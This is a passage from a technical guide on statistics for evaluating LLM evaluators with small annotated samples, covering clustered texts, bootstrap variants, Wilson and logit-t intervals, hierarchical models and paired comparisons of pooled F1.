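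| Templates × variants of each | Standard deviation of the score between tests (points) | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

Every test had 100 problems and the same mix of difficulty. The score varied more than three times as much with ten templates as with 100, because templates explained about three quarters of the variance in how often the model solved a problem. The ordinary intervals were still about 13.5 points wide in every row, so with ten templates they contained the true score only about half the time.

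Resampling whole templates (a form of the bootstrap) helps a lot, but it can only use the templates in the test. The second benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, shows this limit. It has 500 programming tasks from 12 repositories (each holds the code for one software project). Qiu used the published results of 129 AI systems and drew tests of 40 tasks. Resampling whole repositories gave a coverage of 0.91 when the test had eight repositories, 0.82 with four, 0.53 with two and 0.00 with one. With a single repository, every resample is identical, so the interval has no width.

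#### Borrowing the correlation from earlier data

If the test has too few groups to show how much they differ, data from elsewhere can fill the gap. Qiu estimated ρ from a separate set of 15 GSM-Symbolic questions and got 0.74. The ordinary standard error for ten templates was about 3.4 points, so the widened one is

3.4 × √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 3.4 × 2.77 = 9.4 points

The actual standard deviation was 9.2. Widening the intervals this way gave coverage of 0.93 to 0.98 on the tests with fewer templates. On SWE-bench, with ρ taken from ten other systems, coverage was 0.94 to 0.95, even with a single repository.

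It didn't work for pass@16, the probability of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts. Coverage was 0.85 with 20 templates and 0.76 with 10. Estimates of ρ for this score ranged from 0 to 0.61, depending on which 15 questions Qiu used. With 24 questions instead of 15, coverage rose to 0.88 and 0.82.

Qiu tested problem benchmarks, not evaluators that look for errors, so applying the results to texts is an inference. The structure is similar, with texts in place of templates and gold errors in place of problems, and recall is a simple average of hits and misses. F1 isn't an average of right and wrong answers, which may make the widening less reliable, as it was for pass@16, but Qiu's results don't settle this.

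The correlation ρ also depends on the system under test. For most AI systems on SWE-bench, it was between 0.007 and 0.073. A developer can use an older evaluator's ρ to plan a test, but should re-estimate ρ from the new evaluator's results.

### Does the grouping always matter?

Grouping can also make almost no difference to the uncertainty interval. *Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Oral and Maxillofacial Radiologists* tested three models on dental X-rays with 438 findings, and some patients may have had several. The best model found 83.1% of the findings. Resampling whole patients gives a 95% interval of 79.5% to 86.5%, and treating the findings as independent gives 79.6% to 86.6%.

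Bellibatlu and colleagues also checked whether grouping affected their results on reworded prompts. Their 250 summaries for the coherence task came from 92 documents, but accounting for this widened the intervals by at most 0.002. Each document had fewer than three summaries on average, and the study compared two wordings on the same summary, which probably cancelled out much of the difference in difficulty between documents. An earlier version of the analysis misidentified the groups for two other tasks and reported ordinary intervals as if they accounted for grouping.

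*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena and found that clustered standard errors were almost identical to ordinary ones, because hardly any prompt appeared more than once.

#### What counts as a group

Texts can come in groups. Gupta and Kumar's 240 summaries, for example, described only 30 documents. An evaluator that misunderstands a document may misjudge all eight summaries of it, so the document would be the safer unit to count. The same applies to reports that share a template or an author.

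But not every way of grouping texts identifies a source of correlated errors. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared nine pairs of similarly ranked models on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test. The test could not separate four of the pairs when questions were treated as independent. The number of inseparable pairs rose to five when questions were grouped by subdivisions of the subjects, and to all nine when they were grouped by difficulty. The average correlation within the difficulty groups was small (a median of 0.019), but each group contained thousands of questions.

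Qiu had the same issue with MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems without source labels. When Qiu grouped the problems by subject and difficulty, the design effect predicted the spread quite well. But the spread came from each test having a different mix of subjects and difficulty levels. When Qiu kept the mix fixed, ordinary intervals had a coverage of 0.99.

For texts, this means first fixing the mix of types, say 15 contracts and 5 letters, and then calculating ρ from the texts within each type.

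### How many texts should people annotate?

Suppose a developer expects a mean recall of 0.7 and a standard deviation between texts of 0.25, after removing the part that comes from having few errors per text. The total variance of single hits and misses is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Of this, 0.25² = 0.0625 lies between texts, which leaves 0.1475 within them, and ρ is 0.0625 / 0.21 = 0.30. With n texts and m errors in each, the standard error of recall is

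√((0.0625 + 0.1475 / m) / n)

For 20 texts with five errors each, this is √((0.0625 + 0.0295) / 20) = 0.068. Other plans give:

| Texts | Errors per text | Errors in all | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.068 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.062 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.046 |

Doubling the number of errors per text reduces the standard error by 8%, while doubling the number of texts reduces it by 29%. With 20 texts, the standard error can't fall below 0.25 / √20 = 0.056, however many errors each text contains. GSM-Symbolic has an even higher correlation, and Qiu calculates that with 20 templates, going from five to ten problems per template would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%.

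Anglin gives a similar example for a classifier with a score of 0.90 and a ρ of 0.1. With 400 labelled texts in total, the 95% interval extends 0.043 to either side when there are ten texts per person and 0.093 when there are 50.

The developer can also solve the formula for n. A 95% interval of ±0.10 around a recall of 0.7 requires about 36 texts with five errors each, and an interval of ±0.05 requires about 142 such texts.

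The accuracy of these numbers depends on the assumed 0.25. With data from only six questions, Qiu's predictions for GSM-Symbolic had errors ranging from −38% to +20%. With 15 or more questions, nearly all were within about 16%. The planning data should also come from different sources than the test data, because predictions can look more accurate than they are when different summaries of the same document appear in both sets.

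#### What does another text cost?

Adding a text usually takes an annotator longer than marking another error in a text they have already read. Suppose finding a text and reading its source takes an hour, and marking and checking each gold error takes six minutes. Twenty texts with five errors each then take 30 hours. With ten errors each, they take 40 hours and the standard error is 0.062. In the same 40 hours, annotators could cover about 27 texts with five errors each, for a standard error of 0.059. Under these assumptions, texts with ten errors are the better choice only when finding and reading a text takes more than about two hours.

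Expert annotation can be expensive. Bowyer and colleagues mention CUAD, a collection of 510 contracts labelled by law students and checked by lawyers at an estimated cost of $2 million. At roughly $3,900 per contract, going from 20 contracts to 40 would cost almost $80,000. A cheaper option is to give the evaluator whole documents but have people annotate only a randomly chosen part of each, so the same amount of annotation covers more documents.

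Running the evaluator again on the same texts costs far less than adding new ones, but it doesn't replace them. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models judged each item of a benchmark ten times. Because a model tended to repeat its mistakes, the ten verdicts gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, depending on the model and prompt.

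#### Which texts should they be?

These formulas all assume that the annotated texts are a random sample of the texts on which people will use the evaluator. Anglin advises researchers to decide first whether the available texts are such a sample or the whole population. If a company wants to check an archive of 85 contracts and annotates 40 chosen at random, it already knows the results for almost half, which makes the standard error about 27% smaller (a factor of √(1 − 40/85) = 0.73). This reduction doesn't apply if the company will also use the evaluator on future contracts.

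A test that covers many sources can still give the wrong average. When Qiu drew SWE-bench repositories with equal probability, whatever their size, the average score came out 3 to 4 points too low. Suppose an evaluator has a recall of 0.8 on letters and 0.5 on reports, and 90% of a user's texts are letters. A test with 20 of each gives an average recall of 0.65, but the average on the user's texts will be 0.77. Weighting the two results by 90% and 10% corrects this, although the uncertainty of the weighted average then depends mostly on the 20 letters.

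Annotators may also be tempted to choose texts with many errors, because each text yields more labels. Precision and F1 are usually higher on such texts than on ordinary ones.

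## Which confidence interval should be used when there are few texts?

There are two common ways to compute a 95% confidence interval around an evaluator's average score. One takes the average plus or minus about two standard errors. The other, the bootstrap, redraws the sample many times. With only 20 or 40 annotated texts, both usually give intervals that are too narrow, and on some results they fail completely.

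### How does the bootstrap over texts work?

The bootstrap treats the annotated texts as a stand-in for all the texts that the developer might have annotated. For n texts, the steps are:

1. For each text, record the true positives, false positives and false negatives.
2. Draw n texts at random from the n annotated ones, putting each text back after drawing it. Some texts will come up several times and others not at all.
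3. For pooled F1, add up the counts of the drawn texts and calculate F1 once. For mean per-text F1, average the F1 scores of the drawn texts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Sort the results and take the values below which 2.5% and 97.5% of them lie.

This gives the percentile interval. More redraws make its ends steadier, but they add no information about texts that nobody annotated.

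The choice in step 3 can matter a lot. In the earlier example, an evaluator had an F1 of 0.9 on a long report with 40 gold errors and 0.5 on each of four short notes. The result of a redraw depends only on how often the report comes up:

| Times the report comes up | Probability | Pooled F1 | Mean per-text F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 41% | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.87 | 0.66 |
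| 3 | 5% | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| 4 or 5 | 0.7% | 0.90 | 0.82 or 0.90 |

The percentile interval is 0.50 to 0.89 for pooled F1 and 0.50 to 0.74 for the mean. No redraw gives a pooled F1 between 0.50 and 0.83, so the width of the pooled interval mostly reflects whether a redraw includes the one long report.

A refinement called BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) replaces the 2.5% and 97.5% in step 5 with adjusted percentages. Mitra (2026), in *Spark-LLM-Eval*, a description of software for very large evaluations, explains the two corrections. The bias correction z₀ comes from the share of redraws that score below the original sample, converted to a position on the normal curve. The acceleration a measures skewness and comes from recalculating the score with each text left out in turn. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the lower percentage is

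Φ(z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ − 1.96)))

and the upper one has +1.96 in place of −1.96. If z₀ and a are both 0, the result is the percentile interval again.

### Evaluator B's ten texts

Evaluator B had an F1 of 1 on seven texts and 0 on three. The table also shows the interval each method would give for an evaluator with an F1 of 1 on all ten.

| Method | Evaluator B | Ten perfect texts |
|---|---|---|
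| t interval | 0.35 to 1.05 | 1 to 1 |
| Percentile bootstrap over texts | 0.4 to 1.0 | 1 to 1 |
| BCa bootstrap over texts | 0.2 to 0.9 or 0.4 to 0.9 | undefined |
| Percentile bootstrap over single gold errors (recall) | 0.61 to 0.79 | 1 to 1 |
| Wilson interval | 0.40 to 0.89 | 0.72 to 1 |

The t interval (the mean plus or minus 2.26 standard errors) includes impossible scores above 1. Resampling individual errors gives the same falsely narrow interval as calculating it from the number of errors.

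Many redraws have a mean of exactly 0.7, the same as the original sample, and the BCa interval depends on how the software counts these ties when it calculates z₀. If it counts only the redraws below 0.7, the interval starts at 0.2. If it also counts half of the ties, the interval starts at 0.4.

The Wilson interval is for shares, and it applies here only because B's scores are all 0 or 1. It contains every true share p for which the observed share of 0.7 lies within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error comes from p and not from the 0.7:

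|0.7 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.40 and n = 10, the standard error is 0.155, so 0.7 is just within the limit. In general, with x for the observed share and z = 1.96, the interval is

(x + z²/2n ± z × √(x(1 − x)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

It never goes below 0 or above 1, and it always has some width.

For scores between 0 and 1, the Wilson interval is usually too wide. It uses a variance of p(1 − p), which is the largest that scores with a mean of p can have. Evaluator A scored 0.7 on every text but would get the same interval as B, 0.40 to 0.89.

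#### Failures that the sample doesn't contain

If all ten texts have an F1 of 1, every bootstrap redraw also averages 1, so the bootstrap interval is 1 to 1. An evaluator that scores 0 on 10% of all texts and 1 on the rest has a true average of 0.9, but it will score 1 on all ten test texts 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The bootstrap interval misses the true average in all of those tests, so its coverage can't exceed 65%, however many redraws the developer makes. The Wilson interval for ten perfect texts is 0.72 to 1, which contains 0.9.

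The percentile bootstrap interval is also slightly too narrow on ordinary samples. With ten texts and roughly normal scores, it is about 18% narrower than the t interval. This is partly because the means of the resamples vary as if the standard deviation had been calculated with n in the denominator instead of n − 1, and partly because the interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean, where the t interval extends 2.26.

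### Simulations with a known true score

Researchers can measure an interval's coverage only if they know the true value, so they use simulated tests. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), the source of the earlier result on grouped questions, simulates tests to compare several kinds of interval. Under the central limit theorem (CLT), the average of a large sample is approximately normally distributed. The usual interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, relies on this theorem.

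For each experiment, they drew 100 true success rates. For every rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 tests in all. They then counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate.

With independent right-or-wrong questions, both the normal interval and the bootstrap contained the true rate too rarely. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval both came close to their target coverage at every sample size. The Bayesian method starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. After k successes in n questions, the rate has a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. For B's seven successes in ten texts, the interval is 0.39 to 0.89, almost the same as Wilson's.

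The simulation favoured the Bayesian method because the true rates were drawn from the uniform distribution that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with other distributions, including one where nearly all rates were close to 0.83. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on small tests, which is a safer error than being too narrow.

Intervals also collapse to zero width on real benchmarks. When Bowyer and colleagues calculated intervals for models on the 15 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition (AIME II), some normal and bootstrap intervals had zero width, and some normal intervals extended beyond the possible range. With 20 yes-or-no results, a normal interval extends past 1 when the average exceeds 0.84.

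### How many texts does the bootstrap need?

Arawjo ran a larger set of simulations on samples of up to 100 items. The scores were either 0 or 1, continuous between 0 and 1 (like F1), or ratings from 1 to 5. For a single average, the 95% intervals had these coverages on simulated data:

| Scores | Method | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Percentile bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 91.4% |
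| 0 or 1 | BCa bootstrap | 67.8% | 79.2% | 87.9% | 92.9% |
| 0 or 1 | Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Continuous | Percentile bootstrap | 86.2% | 90.5% | 92.3% | 94.0% |
| Continuous | BCa bootstrap | 87.4% | 91.7% | 93.4% | 94.7% |
| Continuous | Logit-t | 95.4% | 95.3% | 95.1% | 95.1% |

Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items and recommends Wilson intervals for 0-or-1 scores and logit-t intervals for continuous scores. The ordinary t interval did little better than the bootstrap on continuous scores, covering the true value 87.9% of the time with 15 items.

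The very low figures for 0-or-1 scores come partly from the choice of scenarios. In seven of the twelve, the true success rate was at most 10% or at least 90%. At a rate of 98%, a sample of 15 contains no failure 74% of the time, and the bootstrap interval then has no width. On samples from real benchmark results, the percentile bootstrap did better:

| Real benchmark scores | 15 items | 50 items | 100 items |
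|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 85.5% | 93.6% | 95.3% |
| Continuous | 91.6% | 94.5% | 96.4% |

With 50 or more ordinary scores, the bootstrap is fairly accurate. But an LLM evaluator that rarely fails has lopsided scores, so its developer has reason to follow Arawjo's advice.

The paper also says that one variant, the smooth bootstrap, reaches its target coverage on continuous scores. Results in the paper's appendix support this for differences between two systems, but not for single averages, where coverage was 88.8% with 15 items and 92.7% with 30.

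Mitra reports a better result for BCa, with coverage of 94.3% for 50 items, compared with 91.2% for the percentile bootstrap. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Arawjo's BCa coverage for 50 continuous scores is also fairly close to the target, at 93.4%, and Mitra simulated a moderately skewed distribution with no pile of identical scores at either end, whereas F1 scores often pile up at 0 and 1. Mitra did not test samples smaller than 50 items, and his software also uses Wilson intervals for shares.

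#### The logit-t interval

The logit-t interval stretches the scale near 0 and 1 so that the interval can't leave it. With m for the mean score and SE for its standard error, a usual way to calculate it is:

1. Convert the mean to its logit, ln(m / (1 − m)).
2. Divide the standard error by m(1 − m), which converts it to the same scale.
3. Add and subtract t standard errors.
4. Convert both ends back with 1 / (1 + e^(−value)).

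Evaluator G had a mean recall of 0.7 on ten texts, with a standard error of 0.095. On the logit scale, the mean is 0.85 and the standard error is 0.095 / (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.45. With a t value of 2.26, the interval runs from −0.18 to 1.87, which converts back to a recall of 0.45 to 0.87. The ordinary t interval would be 0.48 to 0.92. Both ends of the logit-t interval are lower, which suits scores that have more room below the mean than above it.

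If all scores are equal, the standard error is 0 and this method fails too. Arawjo's software, evalstats, then switches to the Clopper-Pearson interval, a cautious method for proportions. For ten texts with perfect scores, that interval would be 0.69 to 1.

Evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would give no interval for B or G. The same minimum applies to the human labels used to correct a judge's bias. Arawjo describes the cut-off as only loosely informed by the simulations, and the appendix recommends Wilson and logit-t for ten or more items. An interval from ten texts therefore has some value, but the developer should show all ten scores next to it.

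### A bootstrap of 15 exam answers

Researchers still bootstrap very small samples, often because their score isn't a simple average and they have no obvious alternative. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three examiners and three language models grade the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. They measured agreement within each panel with Krippendorff's alpha and redrew the 15 answers 5,000 times:

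| | Alpha | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three examiners | 0.36 | −0.09 to 0.71 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.77 | 0.54 to 0.91 |
| Difference | 0.39 | 0.03 to 0.76 |

The models agreed with one another more than the examiners did in 98.5% of the redraws. But the 15 answers come from five participants who each answered the same three questions, and the examiners disagreed mainly on one question, over how to mark participants who reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. One examiner gave three such answers 1 or 2 points out of 10, while the other two gave them 6 to 8. On the ten answers to the other two questions, the panel of models and the panel of examiners both had an alpha of 0.75.

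Redrawing single answers nearly always keeps some answers to the disputed question. Redrawing whole questions would leave that question out of 8 of the 27 possible draws (30%), and in those draws the two panels would agree about equally well. The interval therefore gives too much confidence that models would also agree more than examiners on new questions. A bootstrap over three questions wouldn't be reliable either, because it can draw only ten different combinations.

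Akarajaradwong and colleagues attribute the gap to this one question, and their table of all 15 scores is better evidence for that conclusion than the interval. They also recalculated alpha with each answer left out in turn. The examiners' alpha stayed between 0.23 and 0.49 and the models' between 0.67 and 0.82, so no single answer explains the gap. But this check has the same weakness, because at least four answers to the disputed question always remain in the data.

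### What about pooled F1?

The Wilson and logit-t intervals are for averages of per-text scores, so neither applies directly to pooled F1, which is a ratio of two sums. Bowyer and colleagues tested two methods designed for F1, but both count individual errors.

One is the delta method, which approximates a curved formula by a straight line near the observed value. For F1, it gives

standard error = √(F1 × (1 − F1) × (2 − F1) / (2TP + FP + FN))

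For B, this is √(0.7 × 0.3 × 1.3 / 200) = 0.037, and the 95% interval is 0.63 to 0.77.

The other method is Bayesian. It gives the shares of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two shares. It adds 1 to each count, draws sets of shares from the resulting distribution, calculates F1 for each set and takes the percentiles of the F1 values. In the simulations, these intervals had close to the right coverage, while those from the delta method and the bootstrap had too little.

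The method needs a count of true negatives, which doesn't exist for error spans, but the count makes no difference. F1 depends only on how the other three shares compare with one another, and in a Dirichlet distribution this is independent of the fourth. One can even do without random draws. If q is the share of true positives among all true positives, false positives and false negatives, then

F1 = 2q / (1 + q)

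and q has a Beta(TP + 1, FP + FN + 2) distribution. For B, this is Beta(71, 62), and the interval for F1 is 0.62 to 0.76.

Both intervals are far too narrow for B, whose ten texts support only a range of about 0.40 to 0.89. They are too narrow because both methods treat every hit, miss and false alarm as independent, an assumption that held in the F1 simulation. Dividing B's counts by its design effect of 10 before using the Beta formula gives a more sensible interval of 0.42 to 0.85, but this requires a good estimate of the design effect.

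The methods that work for F1 assume independent errors, and the methods that work with few texts are for averages. Neither Bowyer and colleagues nor Arawjo tested an interval for pooled F1 from a few texts with several errors each. A reasonable stopgap is to multiply the clustered variance of pooled F1 by n / (n − 1) and use its square root as the standard error in the logit-t steps. For B, this gives an interval of 0.31 to 0.92. This method won't help if one long text dominates the counts.

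### A hierarchical model

A hierarchical model describes the variation between texts and the variation within them at the same time. The Bayesian model that reached the right coverage in Bowyer and colleagues' experiment with grouped questions is of this kind. With texts as groups and gold errors as questions, the model for recall is:

1. The evaluator has an average recall θ, and all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely beforehand.
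2. Each text has its own recall, drawn from a Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)) distribution. A small d means large differences between texts.
3. Within a text, the evaluator finds each gold error independently with that text's recall.

To fit the model, a program draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from their starting distributions and weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed counts. It then redraws θ according to these weights and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval. For B, the interval is about 0.41 to 0.90, which is close to the Wilson interval. The model also works for texts on which the evaluator finds only some of the errors.

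Bowyer and colleagues use an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 as the starting distribution for d. The intraclass correlation in this model is 1 / (1 + d), so it starts with a 63% probability of being above 0.5 and only about a 1 in 8,000 probability of being below 0.1. The interval will therefore probably be too wide for an evaluator that is almost equally good on all texts. The further tests by Bowyer and colleagues varied the average success rate but kept the same distribution for d, so they don't show how much this matters. Treating all correlations from 0 to 1 as equally likely would be more neutral.

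#### Extending the model to F1

The same model would overestimate B's F1 if true positives were treated as successes among all true positives, false positives and false negatives. Each of B's good texts has 10 such items (all true positives), while each failed text has 20 (10 false positives and 10 false negatives). Because the model gives texts equal weight, its estimate of F1 would be about 0.8 instead of 0.7.

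A better model treats recall and false alarms separately:

1. The evaluator finds each gold error in a text with that text's recall.
2. The number of false alarms follows a Poisson distribution (the usual one for counts of scattered events), with a rate per 1,000 words that also differs between texts.
3. The logit of recall and the logarithm of the false-alarm rate each follow a normal distribution across texts, and the two may be correlated.

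After fitting the model, the developer takes each plausible set of parameters, simulates many new texts with realistic lengths and numbers of gold errors, and calculates their pooled F1. The percentiles of these scores give the interval.

Like the other methods, the model requires a random sample of independent texts. If the texts come in groups, the model needs another level. It also assumes that, given a text's overall recall, finding one error doesn't make the evaluator more likely to find another. The normal distributions in step 3 fit some evaluators badly, including B, whose recall is always 0 or 1. Twenty texts are too few to check whether the normal distributions fit, and the choice of starting distributions can noticeably affect the result. A developer should fit the model with at least two choices of starting distributions and report all the intervals if they differ.

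### Comparing two evaluators on the same texts

If two evaluators check the same texts, the developer should calculate the difference between their scores on each text and then a confidence interval for the average difference. Hard texts tend to lower both scores, so much of the variation between texts cancels out.

Suppose evaluator H checks the same ten texts as G, which contain five gold errors each:

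| | Recall on the ten texts | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator G | 1, 1, 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.70 |
| Evaluator H | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.80 |
| Difference | 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.10 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 0.105, so the standard error is 0.033 and the t interval is 0.02 to 0.18. If the developer treated the two sets of scores as independent instead of paired, the interval would be −0.16 to 0.36.

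The results on ten texts are still weak evidence that H is better. H found more errors on five texts and the same number on the other five. If the evaluators were equally good, all five differences would favor the same evaluator 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵), so a test that uses only which evaluator did better on each text would not be significant at the 5% level.

For continuous scores, the paired t interval did very well in Arawjo's simulations, with an average coverage of 94.9% to 95.1% at every sample size. Logit-t did about equally well. However, the paired t interval's coverage was as low as 86.7% in the worst scenario. The ordinary t interval probably works for differences between two evaluators, but not for single averages, because the differences are usually more symmetrical than the scores themselves.

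#### Pass or fail on each text

For 0-or-1 scores, such as whether F1 is at least 0.5, Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price interval. Let b be the number of texts on which only the first evaluator passes and c the number on which only the second does. Texts on which both pass or both fail count only towards n. With u = (b + 1) / (n + 2) and v = (c + 1) / (n + 2), the interval is

u − v ± 1.96 × √((u + v − (u − v)²) / (n + 2))

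If the first evaluator alone passes on 6 of 20 texts and the second alone on 1, the observed difference is 0.25 and the interval is −0.02 to 0.48. In the simulations with 15 items, this method's coverage was 99.2%, compared with 62.9% for the percentile bootstrap. With 100 items, coverage was 96.7% and 88.6%, respectively.

For such pairs, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model, which did better than the non-Bayesian methods in their simulations. In Arawjo's simulations, the model's average coverage was similar to that of Bonett-Price, but its worst-case coverage was slightly lower (89.0% compared with 91.7%). Arawjo also reports that the model performs worse beyond about 125 items.

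An interval method with good coverage may rarely detect real differences when there are few texts. Arawjo had a small model, Gemma 3 1B, sort 120 support tickets with eight different prompts and then drew many tests of 20 tickets. With the intervals widened to account for the 28 comparisons between pairs of prompts, at least one bootstrap interval missed the true difference in about 90% of the tests, compared with 0.6% for Bonett-Price. But the Bonett-Price intervals ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of the 20-ticket tests, compared with 97% of tests with 80 tickets.

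#### Differences in pooled F1

Each round of a bootstrap for the difference in pooled F1 draws a single set of texts, calculates both evaluators' pooled F1 on that set and subtracts one score from the other. Drawing separate sets for the two evaluators would lose the benefit of pairing.

A standard error clustered by text also works for the difference between two evaluators' pooled F1 scores. For each text, an evaluator's value is 2TP − F1 × (2TP + FP + FN), where F1 is its pooled score, divided by its sum of 2TP + FP + FN over all texts. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two evaluators' values on each text. With few texts, both methods have the same weaknesses as they do for a single pooled F1.

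### Choosing an interval

The table is for about 15 to 100 independent texts.

| Score | Interval |
|---|---|
| Share of texts that pass a threshold | Wilson |
| Mean per-text F1, precision or recall | Logit-t |
| Pooled recall | Hierarchical model, or clustered standard error with logit-t |
| Pooled F1 | Clustered standard error with logit-t, or the two-part hierarchical model (both untested with few texts) |
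| Difference in mean per-text F1 | Paired t |
| Difference in the share of texts that pass | Bonett-Price |
| Difference in pooled F1 | Clustered standard error of the difference, with a bootstrap over shared texts as a rough check |
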